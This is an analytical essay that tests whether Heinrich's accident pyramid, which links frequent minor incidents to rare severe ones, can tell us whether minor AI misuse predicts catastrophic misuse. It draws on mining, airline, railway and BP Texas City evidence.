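# Does Frequent Minor AI Misuse Foreshadow Rare Catastrophic Misuse?

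## What does the accident pyramid claim, and why apply it to AI misuse?

The accident pyramid is a theory of industrial safety which holds that serious accidents are related to a much larger number of minor accidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed it in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. Safety managers have since drawn it as a triangle or pyramid, with one serious injury at the tip and hundreds of harmless mishaps at the base. A single factory has too few serious accidents to learn much from them, but it has minor ones every week. If the two are related, a manager can learn something about serious accidents by tracking minor ones.

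The same reasoning could apply to artificial intelligence (AI). People already misuse AI systems for spam, fraud and low-grade hacking, and some researchers fear that somebody will use them to help carry out a biological attack or a national-scale cyberattack. Researchers can count at least some of the minor cases. Whether that count is evidence about the risk of catastrophe depends on exactly what the pyramid claims and how closely deliberate harm resembles the accidents Heinrich described.

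### Where the ratios came from

Heinrich estimated that in a group of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. The word "major" misleads modern readers because Heinrich used it for any case reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, as Manuele (2011) found by reviewing all four editions of the book for *Reviewing Heinrich*. A worker who went to a doctor for a few stitches could therefore count as the one major injury. A "minor" injury was a scratch or bruise that needed first aid. The ratio does not separate deaths from other reported injuries, and it has no category for an event that kills many people at once.

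It is unclear what data the 300:29:1 ratio is based on. Popular accounts cite about 75,000 accident records, but the passages that Manuele quotes tie those records (12,000 closed insurance claims and 63,000 cases from plant owners) to a different figure of Heinrich's, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents. Heinrich originally attributed the ratio only to an "absorbing study", which he described in the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, as a study of over 5,000 cases. Manuele doubts that this database ever existed, because 5,000 cases in those proportions would include more than 4,500 accidents in which nobody was hurt, and firms rarely opened a file on such an accident.

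Nobody can now check Heinrich's number, because the research behind it is lost. Manuele asked Dan Petersen, co-author of the later fifth edition, whether he had located the research, and Petersen answered that he had had to rely on the earlier editions. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reports a reply from the safety writer Paul Difford, who pointed out that no surviving evidence shows Heinrich was wrong, either. That is fair, but a lack of contrary evidence is little reason to trust a specific number.

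Others later calculated their own ratios. The best known are Frank Bird's, usually dated 1969, which came from about 1.7 million accident reports by almost 300 companies. Fletcher studied 50 plants of one multinational company in 1972, and Tye used reports from 2,000 enterprises in 1975. Rebbitt lists their results alongside Heinrich's.

| Study | Tip of the pyramid | Levels below |
|---|---|---|
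| Heinrich, 1931 | 1 major injury | 29 minor injuries; 300 accidents without injury |
| Bird, 1969 | 1 major injury | 10 minor injuries; 30 cases of property damage; 600 events without injury |
| Fletcher, 1972 | 1 major injury | 19 minor injuries; 175 near misses and damage-only events |
| Tye, 1975 | 1 death | 3 minor injuries; 50 first-aid cases; 80 cases of property damage; 400 events without injury |

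The four studies used different levels, so the differences between their results are hard to interpret. Figures from Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, are more informative because one body collected them. For each reportable injury, food manufacturing had 48 events without injury and construction had 3,569.

### Four claims that share one picture

Mild mishaps outnumber grave ones in almost any collection, whether or not they are related, so a pyramid shape by itself proves very little. People who cite the pyramid usually mean something more, and they tend to conflate four claims.

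The boldest claim is that a *fixed ratio* of minor to major events holds everywhere, or at least throughout an industry. Supporting it would require complete counts at every level, from many sites using the same definitions, and the resulting ratios would have to agree. The difference between the food and construction ratios is already evidence against a universal one. A ratio could still hold steady within one firm, and Rebbitt advises companies to calculate their own from past records and investigate when it drifts.

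A *correlation* is a weaker claim, that sites or periods with more minor events also have more major ones. It can hold even if the ratio differs between industries. Testing it requires comparing many sites or years and adjusting for hours worked, since a plant with 10,000 workers will have more cuts and more deaths than a plant with 100, whatever causes them. It also requires honest reporting, because a manager who hides small injuries makes a dangerous site look safe. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a study in a mining journal, supports a version of this claim, with caveats, for deaths in the year after the minor incidents.

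The *common-cause hypothesis* holds that minor and major events arise from the same causes, so removing the causes of the minor ones prevents the major ones. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) rightly treats this as a tenet separate from the ratio, because counting events cannot establish it. Someone has to investigate both kinds of event, tracing causes well beyond the last error before the injury, and compare the findings. Such evidence is often lacking. Manuele examined more than 1,700 incident reports by supervisors and investigation teams and judged the information on causes inadequate in about 80% of them.

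Managers most want to believe the *prevention claim*, which holds that reducing the number of minor events will also reduce the number of major ones. Bird and his co-author George Germain gave it a strong form, in which preventing near misses and minor incidents shrinks the whole pyramid in proportion. The claim resembles the common-cause hypothesis but is stronger, because a manager can reduce minor events without addressing any cause they share with major ones. For example, gloves prevent cuts but don't keep a storage tank from overflowing, even if the same poor maintenance led to both the sharp edges and the faulty tank gauge. A proper test would compare the number of major events at sites that cut their minor events with the number at comparable sites that did not, over a period long enough to detect a difference.

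The same four claims can be made about AI misuse, and a person can again accept one and reject the next. For example, AI-written fraud and the risk of a biological attack could rise together simply because AI systems were becoming more capable and more people were using them. That correlation would not be a reason to expect better spam filters to make a biological attack less likely.

### "Similar" accidents

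Heinrich's defenders reply that he never meant that every kind of minor accident foretells every kind of major one. Carsten Busch published his notes on the 1941 second edition of Heinrich's book as *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011). He found that Heinrich spoke of *similar* accidents, and he thinks later users lost this key word. Busch argues that a reader who keeps it in mind will hardly expect fewer slips and falls to mean fewer refinery explosions, and he points to the investigations of the Texas City explosion. He also argues that Heinrich did not treat 300:29:1 as a law. Heinrich conceded that the number of no-injury accidents would probably never be known exactly, and some pages later he used a quite different ratio, 2,553:82:1. Few people who discuss Heinrich's ideas have read his work, according to the publisher's summary of Busch's *Preventing Industrial Accidents* (2021).

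The defence is good but incomplete. Manuele, who had all the editions, shows that the word "similar" was missing in 1931. Heinrich instead wrote on a chart in that first edition that the 330 accidents "all have the same cause". In 1941 he dropped that sentence and added "similar" and "of the same kind", and in the third edition he added that the accidents involve the same person. He explained none of these changes. So the qualification is Heinrich's own, but he added it only after the first edition, and the people who dropped it could have found the unqualified version there.

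The qualification also undermines the fixed ratio, though neither side makes much of this. Manuele gives the example of a construction worker who backs into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. Heinrich's figures would give him ten chances in eleven of no injury, which is absurd. Once accidents are grouped by kind, each kind has its own ratio of minor to serious outcomes, very high for paper cuts and very low for falls from the tenth floor. Heinrich's ratio is at best an average across kinds, and most of the events it counts may be of kinds that never kill anyone. A large number of minor events is therefore not a warning of serious ones until someone has shown which kinds of events they are.

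Manuele and Busch disagree less than their tone suggests. Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones where a high energy source was present, as with powered vehicles or electrical contacts. This is a usable standard for judging whether minor and severe accidents are similar, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI misuse. Writing a fraudulent email and planning a biological attack may involve the same chatbot but differ in who does them, what skills and materials the person needs, and which defences would have to be overcome. The argument for extending the pyramid to AI depends largely on which of these similarities and differences matter.

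### Minor and catastrophic misuse

*Minor misuse* here means deliberate harmful use of AI that does limited damage in each case, such as spam, ordinary fraud and low-grade hacking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the example of a moderately resourced criminal group that attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group uses AI to collect email addresses, write the malicious software and compose convincing messages. AI reduces the expertise and time each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The combined losses could be very large, but the misuse still counts as minor because the term refers to the damage in each case, not the total.

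*Catastrophic misuse* means deliberate use of AI that contributes to mass casualties or to damage on a national scale, mainly through biological or cyber attacks. A hypothetical example is a group that relied on an AI system's help to produce and release a pathogen that killed thousands of people. The boundary between minor and catastrophic misuse is not sharp. Ransomware is minor misuse if it closes one dental practice, but would not be if it shut down most of a country's hospitals.

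In both categories, unlike in the cases in Heinrich's files, somebody intends the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people cause harm deliberately, from accidents, in which harm occurs even though the developers meant well and took reasonable precautions. The difference matters to the pyramid because Heinrich's reasoning depends on chance determining how bad the outcome is. Suppose a worker walks under a suspended load many times. Usually nothing falls, occasionally something grazes him, and once something falls and kills him. Because he does the same thing each time, an observer can learn something about the fatal occasion from the harmless ones.

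A fraudster, by contrast, chooses his victim and roughly how much harm to do. If he sends 330 fraudulent emails, none of them will happen to cause an epidemic. Chance still plays some part in deliberate harm, since malicious software can spread well beyond its intended target, but the severity of an attack depends far more on what the attacker wants and is able to do. Intent also complicates the prevention claim. Repairing a loose guard rail does not create a new hazard elsewhere, but when a company closes one route to fraud, the fraudster looks for another.

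Minor and catastrophic misuse could still be linked. The same people might move from small crimes to large ones, or the same weak safeguard, such as a refusal or an account ban, might fail in both cases. These would be common causes of a sort, though not the ones Heinrich had in mind.

### Early warnings, or a poor guide to the future?

Researchers on AI risk have taken positions that bear on the question, usually without mentioning the pyramid. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They draw on aviation, nuclear power and civil infrastructure to argue that a near miss or smaller incident often gives early warning of a failure that later does serious harm. This lesson rests on a belief they attribute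 to engineers of safety-critical systems, that people can often anticipate and avoid catastrophic accidents by attending to process and learning from near misses. Their example is Chernobyl, where the International Atomic Energy Agency found violations of operating rules as well as flaws in the reactor's design. They therefore want serious incidents to trigger new reviews of an AI company.

Ziosi and colleagues are more cautious. They describe public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor, as useful references for what might go wrong. But many of these collections depend on voluntary reports, so an incident may be recorded because it attracted attention rather than because it was likely or severe. They add that past incidents may not reflect future ones, just as past performance in financial markets is a poor guide to future returns. They also note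 that historical data on rare and very severe risks may be sparse or absent, so analysts may have to rely on expert judgement instead.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, and they share two authors, Stephen Casper and Henry Papadatos, though both papers state that authorship does not imply agreement with everything in them. Brundage and colleagues discuss what an organisation can learn by studying a particular failure in detail, which is closest to the common-cause hypothesis. They give no ratio and do not propose forecasting from incident counts. Ziosi and colleagues mainly doubt the fixed ratio and the correlation, because both need a record that represents what happened. The view that one well-investigated incident can expose a dangerous weakness is consistent with the view that a database of a thousand incidents is little help in estimating the odds of a catastrophe.

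The harder step in applying the auditing paper's lesson is moving from accidents to intentional misuse. The paper calls for auditors to examine both intentional misuse and unintended system behaviour, but its lesson about near misses comes from reactors and aircraft, where almost nobody was trying to cause the disaster. The paper does say that experience from other industries leaves the distinctive problems of AI unsolved, and misuse by a determined person is presumably one of them.

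The pyramid is also harder to test for AI because there is no publicly known case of catastrophic misuse, as defined above. Nobody can calculate a ratio of minor to catastrophic cases, check whether the two are correlated, or observe whether reducing minor misuse also reduces catastrophic misuse. The common-cause hypothesis is the only one of the four claims that researchers can examine directly before a catastrophe occurs, by comparing what each kind of misuse requires. Evidence on the other three has to come from industries with enough deaths to analyze statistically.

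## Do minor injuries predict deaths in the industries that have checked?

Minor injuries do predict deaths in American mining, but only weakly once researchers account for the size of the mine. US mines must report deaths, injuries, certain dangerous events and the hours their employees work to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration. Each mine keeps the same identification number from year to year, so researchers can count its minor incidents in one year and check whether anyone died there in the next.

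Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore, two US government researchers, did this in *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. *Heinrich Revisited* presents the same results to the mining industry and adds a breakdown by cause, so the two papers count as one test.

### The mine records

The data run from 2000 to 2012 and cover 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years. (*Heinrich Revisited* gives 27,466, but the counts for each type of mine add up to 27,446.) Nearly half were sand and gravel operations, and a fifth were coal mines. The researchers sorted nonfatal incidents into four levels, from most to least severe. Permanently disabling injuries are the first level. Lost-time injuries kept someone off work or on restricted duties. Reportable injuries needed more than first aid but led to no lost working days. Near misses, in this dataset,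 are events that injured nobody but that the law required the mine to report.

Yorio and Moore used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a mine having at least one death in a given year changed with its number of incidents at each level in the year before. The method produces an odds ratio. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional incident multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.10, and a ratio of 1 means no relation. They first tested each level alone, then tested all four together while adjusting for hours worked.

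| Incident in the previous year | Number, 2000–2012 | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Lost-time injury | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Before adjustment for other variables, incidents at every level predicted deaths, and a single disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death more than sixfold. After adjustment, the estimated multiplier for a disabling injury fell to 1.37, with a plausible range from 1.05 to 1.82. Near misses still had a small effect that is unlikely to be due to chance. Lost-time and reportable injuries, by far the most common incidents in the table, no longer improved the prediction beyond what the other variables provided.

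### Why hours worked matter

The unadjusted figures partly reflect mine size, since more hours of work bring more injuries and more deaths. In the adjusted model, a mine with ten times the working hours of another had about six times the odds of a fatal year, even if both reported the same number of incidents.

Yorio and Moore worried that controlling for hours worked could hide some of the real relation between minor incidents and deaths, because hours affect both. *Heinrich Revisited* therefore treats the unadjusted result as an upper bound and the adjusted result as a lower bound. The adjusted result is more useful for judging the pyramid, though, because a manager already knows how big the mine is and wants to know what the injury count adds.

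A simpler comparison also suggests that it adds something. Yorio and Moore calculated incidents per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Mines that went on to have a fatal year had averaged 3.62 lost-time injuries, compared with 1.70 at other mines. The gap was proportionally much wider for near misses, at 1.21 compared with 0.18.

The adjusted model added the other three kinds of incident at the same time as the hours. Mines with many lost-time injuries also tend to have many reportable ones, so each count may have lost significance partly because the model also included the other. *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by adjusting for hours but testing each kind of incident separately, using 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. It found significant odds ratios of 1.02 for lost-time injuries and 1.04 for reportable injuries, but no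 significant effect for disabling injuries. The odds ratio for near misses was 1.03.

The injury results varied with the years studied and the statistical model used. Only the near-miss result was consistent across both adjusted analyses, and this is not a fully independent replication, because both studies cover 2006 to 2012 and include many of the same mines.

The effect is also small in practical terms. The active years that Yorio and Moore report for each group of mines add up to roughly 215,000 mine-years, and 668 of those included a death. The average risk was therefore about one in 320 a year. One more near miss would raise it to about one in 314, and one more disabling injury to about one in 235. This could help a regulator decide which mines to inspect, especially where a mine has had dozens of near misses, but the effect is too small to show that a death is likely at a particular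 mine next year.

Counts of AI misuse also need to be adjusted for the amount of use, because a count that rises in proportion to use isn't evidence that AI systems or their users have become more dangerous.

### How to define "minor"

The results also depend on how researchers define severity. Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total working days lost to injuries in a year. Compared with mines that had lost no days, those that lost more than 100 had 17.34 times the odds of a death the next year, or 2.69 times after adjusting for hours. Mines that lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds after the same adjustment. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer were no different from mines that lost none.

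This looks much more like Heinrich's pyramid, with the effect growing as the harm grows. But the researchers chose the cut-offs after trying various groupings to see where the effect changed, which makes a neat pattern easier to find. They acknowledge this, writing that stronger evidence for the triangle appears "with some modest data manipulation". I would not put much weight on how neat the pattern is until someone finds it again in new data with the same cut-offs.

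### Roof falls, trucks and Upper Big Branch

*Heinrich Revisited* found that near misses and deaths had very different mixes of causes. Roof falls made up 73% of near misses but caused 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which covers the vehicles and conveyors that move material, caused 29% of deaths and less than 1% of near misses.

The law explains much of the mismatch. Even if nobody is hurt, mines must report an unplanned roof fall, a hoist failure or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. They don't have to report a truck that narrowly misses a miner, so the records contain few such events however often they happen. The apparent base of the pyramid therefore partly reflects which events regulators chose to ask about.

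That list may also explain why near misses predicted deaths more reliably than ordinary injuries did. Yorio and Moore point out that about three-quarters of the near misses were falls of rock from a roof or a working face, which could easily have killed someone standing underneath. They speculate that near misses and disabling injuries have more causes in common with deaths than lesser injuries do. This is plausible for the rock falls but less so for the disabling injuries, because nearly half of those came from handling materials, which is not among the ten leading causes of death. There were too few deaths for the researchers to settle the matter by testing each cause separately.

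A second limitation, which matters more for catastrophe, is that the study tests whether minor incidents predict deaths, not whether they predict disasters. The mines in the study had 772 deaths, but the analysis recorded only whether a mine had any deaths in a given year. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 people, therefore counts the same as an accident that killed one truck driver. This is statistically reasonable, since one disaster could otherwise dominate the results. But most of the fatal events killed one person, so the odds ratios would hardly change if minor incidents predicted those deaths but had no relation to explosions.

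### Airlines and building sites

Outside mining, some studies have found no positive relation, or even an inverse one. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major US jet airlines from January 1990 through March 1996 in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000). For each airline, they measured non-fatal events per 100,000 departures and the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. If the pyramid held, airlines with higher rates of non-fatal events should have had a higher death risk.

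The correlations with passenger deaths were all negative, at −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions.) Airlines with more non-fatal incidents and accidents had, if anything, fewer passenger deaths.

The airline data don't support the pyramid, but they are too sparse to establish the reverse, that airlines with more minor accidents are safer. Barnett and Wang also found no statistically significant difference in death risk among the large established carriers, which had only 15 fatal accidents between them from 1987 to 1996. USAir had the worst record, with about five times the risk of the others, but in the previous decade its risk had been about a fifth of theirs. If luck decides most of the ranking, nothing can correlate with it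 reliably.

Trends over time don't support the pyramid either. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents on major US domestic airlines doubled while passengers' risk of death fell by about two-thirds. Better reporting may account for some of the increase. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) later found a correlation of −0.18 between yearly accidents per million departures and yearly death risk from 1987 to 2006, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 20 years of data.

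Barnett also offers a reason why nonfatal accidents might not predict deaths. In 1983 an Air Canada jet ran out of fuel at cruising altitude, and the pilots landed it on an abandoned airstrip with only minor injuries on board. The event counts as an accident, but it also showed that a skilled crew could prevent a disaster. Misuse that a safeguard stops is similarly ambiguous, because it is evidence both that somebody tried and that the safeguard worked.

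Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, compared fatal and non-fatal accident rates in Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. In both industries, deaths tended to be more frequent when non-fatal accidents were less frequent, but the relation was statistically significant only in construction. They took this as support for the view that different types of accident have different causes.

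They also warned that statistics on non-fatal accidents depend on how people record them. Builders who fear losing their jobs may not report a sprain, whereas deaths are hard to hide. Construction deaths in the study became more frequent as building work declined, so a slump could have both raised the death rate and discouraged workers from reporting injuries. The 15 years of national figures can't distinguish that explanation from a real difference between the causes of fatal and non-fatal accidents.

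The same difficulty affects a comparison of US states by Mendeloff and Burns (2013), which Yorio and colleagues cite. There too, states with higher death rates tended to have lower recorded rates of non-fatal injury. Either those states really had fewer non-fatal injuries, or they recorded a smaller share of them. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it would make a low injury count a bad sign.

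### Do the causes match?

*The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents* (2002), a University of Strathclyde thesis, directly compared the causes of minor and major events. It examined 240 incidents at one British railway company. Some had caused death or injury, others had caused damage, and the rest were near misses. The thesis assigned 750 causes to these incidents using a list of 21 types, then checked whether each type was equally common at all three levels of severity.

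Only three types differed significantly: errors due to lack of knowledge, training, and procedures. The thesis calls this "qualified support" for the common-cause hypothesis. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents and near misses from one British railway company. Yorio and Moore cite earlier work by Wright and van der Schaaf as finding consistent causes.

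That finding does need to be qualified. With 21 types and three levels, each category had only about a dozen causes on average, so the test could easily have missed real differences. Broad types also make different causes look alike. Poor communication might contribute to both a bruised hand and a train collision without the same fix preventing both. And because the thesis grouped deaths with injuries, it did not test whether deaths in particular have the same causes as near misses.

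Evidence for common causes is more persuasive when the events are all of the same kind. In *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007) studied Dutch trains that had passed a stop signal and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. This is easy to believe, because the outcome depends largely on whether another train is in the way.

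Linda Bellamy reached a broader version of this conclusion in 2015 from 23,000 serious reportable incidents. According to Yorio and colleagues, she found that frequent, less severe incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same category of hazard. On this view, an industry has a separate pyramid for each category of hazard, which is close to what Busch thinks Heinrich meant by "similar" accidents.

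### Manuele's criticism and the defenders' reply

Besides objecting to Heinrich's missing data, Manuele argues that deaths and severe injuries often occur without any warning from lesser incidents, so reducing lesser incidents will not reduce severe injuries proportionally. He also thinks Heinrich's claim that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents did even more harm than the ratio. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Manuele believes this claim led companies to correct workers' behaviour when they should have changed the system in which people worked.

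Michael Taubitz, a former global safety director at General Motors, told the magazine that he and his colleagues noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed people had nothing to do with sprains and strains. He said Heinrich's triangle was "a huge barrier" when they tried to persuade senior managers of this. The managers believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would eliminate deaths too.

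Bob LoMastro, a safety trainer, replied that critics take Heinrich too literally. He thinks that the numbers were never meant as statistics, and that the important point is that people have chances to correct the hazard before most big accidents. Safety+Health also notes that Heinrich did not simply blame workers, since one of his axioms makes management responsible for preventing accidents.

LoMastro may well be right that investigators usually find earlier warnings after a disaster. Such warnings are useful in advance only if they are more common before disasters than at other times, and looking back from disasters cannot establish that. In the mine studies, which look forward, fatal years tended to follow years with more near misses. But there were 22,140 near misses and only 668 fatal years, so the great majority of near misses cannot each have preceded a death. A correlation this weak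 is compatible with Manuele's claim that many deaths come without warning.

### Which of the four claims survive?

The mining data do not show a fixed ratio of minor injuries to deaths. For each year with a death, the mines had about two disabling injuries, 149 lost-time injuries, 71 reportable injuries and 33 near misses. These counts do not form a pyramid, since there are fewer reportable injuries than lost-time injuries and fewer near misses than either. Near misses are scarce because the law makes so few of them reportable. Yorio and Moore conclude that there is no "hard and fast ratio", and they cite research on medication errors in healthcare that found none either.

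Estimates of how many near misses have the same effect on the odds of a death as one disabling injury also vary. Both mine papers give a figure of about 83, apparently by dividing 6.63 by 0.08. But odds ratios multiply, so the unadjusted results imply about 25, and the adjusted ones about 16.

Mining shows a small correlation, which is most reliable for near misses. US airlines showed no correlation, and in Finnish construction it was negative. The correlation would need to be checked in any new field, such as AI misuse, before anyone assumes it holds there.

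The *common-cause hypothesis* still has support for events of the same kind, though the railway evidence is thin and Bellamy's finding is the main reason to extend it to other industries. For AI, the total number of misuse cases is therefore less informative than the number that resemble the early stages of a particular catastrophe.

None of these studies tests the *prevention claim*. The mine researchers nevertheless expect that reducing minor incidents will reduce deaths by some unknown amount. *Heinrich Revisited* argues that this could happen even without common causes, because a campaign against small injuries might improve a mine's whole safety culture, for instance by teaching workers to notice risks. This is possible, but the researchers did not measure safety culture or compare mines with and without such campaigns. Yorio and colleagues are more careful, and warn that a strict focus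 on small incidents could raise the risk of deaths if it draws effort away from lethal hazards.

They also found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a fatal event, after adjusting for hours worked. The most likely explanation is that a death made people more willing to report near misses, not that the mines had become more dangerous. A manager told to reduce near misses could therefore lower the count by discouraging reports, without making the mine any safer.

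## What did injury rates miss at Texas City?

The injury rate at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, was improving in the years before an explosion there killed 15 people on 23 March 2005. The rate mostly reflected everyday accidents such as falls and cuts, so managers could not use it to judge whether a tower of flammable liquid was likely to overflow. They could have learned about that risk from other small events at the refinery, which BP recorded but mostly ignored.

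Texas City is a single case, but the mine data provide little evidence about disasters of its kind. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), for which the agency's staff conducted 370 interviews and reviewed over 30,000 documents.

### The overfilled tower

The accident began in a 170-foot distillation tower, which separated a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier parts. Workers were restarting it after maintenance. The night shift filled the bottom of the tower well past the level in the written procedure, then stopped so that the day shift could continue. The level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet. It showed 99% of its range, but the liquid had reached about 13 feet. One alarm sounded and stayed on, but the backup alarm never sounded.

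The day shift resumed pumping liquid in at 9:51 a.m. and continued for about three hours while little or none flowed out. The control board operator had closed the outlet valve because he thought he had been told not to send the heavier liquid to storage. The colleague who gave the instruction believed he had been talking about the lighter liquid.

The level instrument was wrongly calibrated, so its reading did not reveal the mistake. The reading fell slowly through the morning, as the operator expected while the tower warmed up. At 1:04 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. Nobody could check the level by eye because the glass gauge on the tower had been too dirty to read for several years.

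By then the pressure had risen and the operator had opened the outlet valve, but the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The liquid in the tower expanded, and at 1:14 p.m. it spilled into a pipe at the top. This pipe ran down the outside of the tower to three relief valves, and the weight of the liquid in it forced them open for six minutes.

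The valves released about 51,900 gallons into a system that ended in a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching material released in an emergency. The drum was too small to hold it all, and its 113-foot stack was open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack, fell to the ground and evaporated into a flammable cloud. A diesel pickup truck idling about 25 feet from the drum most likely ignited the cloud.

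All 15 people killed were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum. None of these contractors was needed for the startup. The explosion injured another 180 people, 66 of them seriously.

### A "best ever" injury rate

Eight months earlier, in July 2004, the refinery's leaders had told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the site had its "best ever" recordable injury rate. This rate is the number of work injuries the law requires employers to record, divided by hours worked. The US government leaves deaths out of the rate. BP included them but, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, counted each death the same as an injury, so a death raised BP's rate no more than a cut that needed stitches.

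Other figures from the same period were much less reassuring.

| Measure at Texas City | Result |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | "Best ever" in July 2004 |
| Deaths | 3 in 2004 |
| Losses of containment (leaks and other escapes of material) | 399 in 2002; 607 in 2004 |
| Process-safety action items closed | 95% in 2002; 79% in 2004 |
| Action items from process-safety incident investigations closed | 33% at the end of 2004 |

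Only one of the three deaths, a contractor's fall inside a tower in May, came before the July presentation. In September, hot water and steam fatally burned two workers who were opening a pipe. The May death casts doubt on the injury rate even for its intended purpose, since falls are among the accidents it is supposed to track. A ruptured furnace pipe had also caused a fire in March that did $30 million of damage, but a fire like that affects the injury rate only if it hurts someone.

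Recorded losses of containment may have risen because workers became more willing to report leaks, as mines did with near misses after a death. But other evidence also suggested that process safety was getting worse. The refinery's equipment was available for use less of the time in 2004 than in 2002, and by August 2004 Texas City accounted for over 90% of that year's financial losses from process-safety incidents at BP's refineries.

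### Why falls and explosions have different causes

*Personal safety* means preventing everyday injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts, while *process safety* means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, made this distinction central to its review. BP set up the panel on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation to examine safety at its five US refineries.

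A personal hazard is usually close to the worker, who has at least some control over it. The protections are fairly simple, such as a machine guard, protective clothing or training in how to recognise the danger. Process safety depends on a larger system of equipment design, inspections, alarms, operating procedures and staff who understand them. A failure of that system can hurt workers who have no control over it, and the contractors who died at Texas City could not have saved themselves by being more careful on the trailer steps.

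The two kinds of hazard also differ in how soon people notice a problem. A slippery staircase is likely to hurt someone within months, but an unreadable gauge may hurt nobody for years, because an accident also requires a bad level reading, a closed valve and a failed alarm. During those years, the injury rate can keep falling while the plant becomes more dangerous.

The Baker Panel believed that most personal and process safety accidents have root causes in the systems a facility uses to prevent them. The common-cause hypothesis is probably true in that general sense. But the panel also believed that a company can have an effective system for personal safety without having one for process safety, and it thought BP was such a company.

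### What BP rewarded

BP's managers in Texas City had reasons to focus on injuries. In a 2001 presentation, they warned that a worker would die within three or four years unless safety improved significantly. They also said unsafe acts caused 90% of the refinery's injuries, close to Heinrich's 88%. They called for more workers to join a programme in which people observed others at work and corrected unsafe behaviour.

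BP expanded this programme in 2004, and staff reported 48,000 observations that year. The programme did not typically cover process safety, so the number of observations could grow without anyone checking the tower's instruments. Someone who believed in the accident pyramid might still have seen the observations as an unusually thorough record of its base.

The bonus plan at Texas City also rewarded low injury rates. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, cost measures determined 50% of the bonus and safety determined 10%. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, so a manager could earn the safety part of the bonus without fixing any leaks. The Baker Panel gives a higher figure for safety at BP's US refineries in general, typically 30% of the bonus.

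There is some direct evidence that the bonus formula affected what people did. BP had once counted closed process-safety action items in the formula, but stopped in 2003. The refinery's process-safety manager said that the share of items closed had fallen since then. This before-and-after comparison covers one site during a period of financial pressure, so it can't show how much of the decline was due to the bonus. But a decline is what one would expect if people put less effort into work that no longer affected their pay.

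Rewards can also distort the records. After the furnace fire in March 2004, BP's investigators concluded that incentives at the refinery "may encourage hiding mistakes". If so, some of the improvement in the injury rate may not have been real, though the investigators were not studying that rate in particular.

Injury rates were only one of the reasons BP neglected process safety. After merging with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, BP sought to cut its refineries' cash costs by 25%, and Texas City nearly met that target. Managers also had information besides injury rates. A study that BP ordered in 2002 warned that a major incident was possible at Texas City because of its many hydrocarbon releases. In 2004 three of BP's process-safety engineers, including the process-safety manager at Texas City, wrote in a published article that measures such as days away from work were a poor guide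 to process safety.

The good injury rate made these warnings easier to discount. BP executives said they thought safety was heading in the right direction as injury figures improved. The federal workplace-safety regulator also relied on injury rates. Its national practice was to inspect sites with high rates, which left it with less attention for rare catastrophes.

### Earlier releases from the same stack

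Supporters of the pyramid can also find good evidence at Texas City. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board documented eight serious incidents involving the same unit's blowdown drum from 1994 to 2004. Two led to fires. In six, the system released a vapour cloud at or near ground level that could have exploded if ignited.

The first, in February 1994, closely resembled the later disaster. Another distillation tower in the unit filled with liquid because a blockage kept it from draining, and a faulty level instrument misled the operators. Relief valves opened and vapour poured out of the blowdown stack. That time, workers shut down the unit and sprayed water over the area until the release stopped.

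Amoco and BP did little with these warnings. The Board writes in its summary that neither company investigated the releases, but in its detailed account that three of the eight led to an investigation. In either case, at least five were not investigated. BP also had no trend data that would have shown that the releases were a recurring problem.

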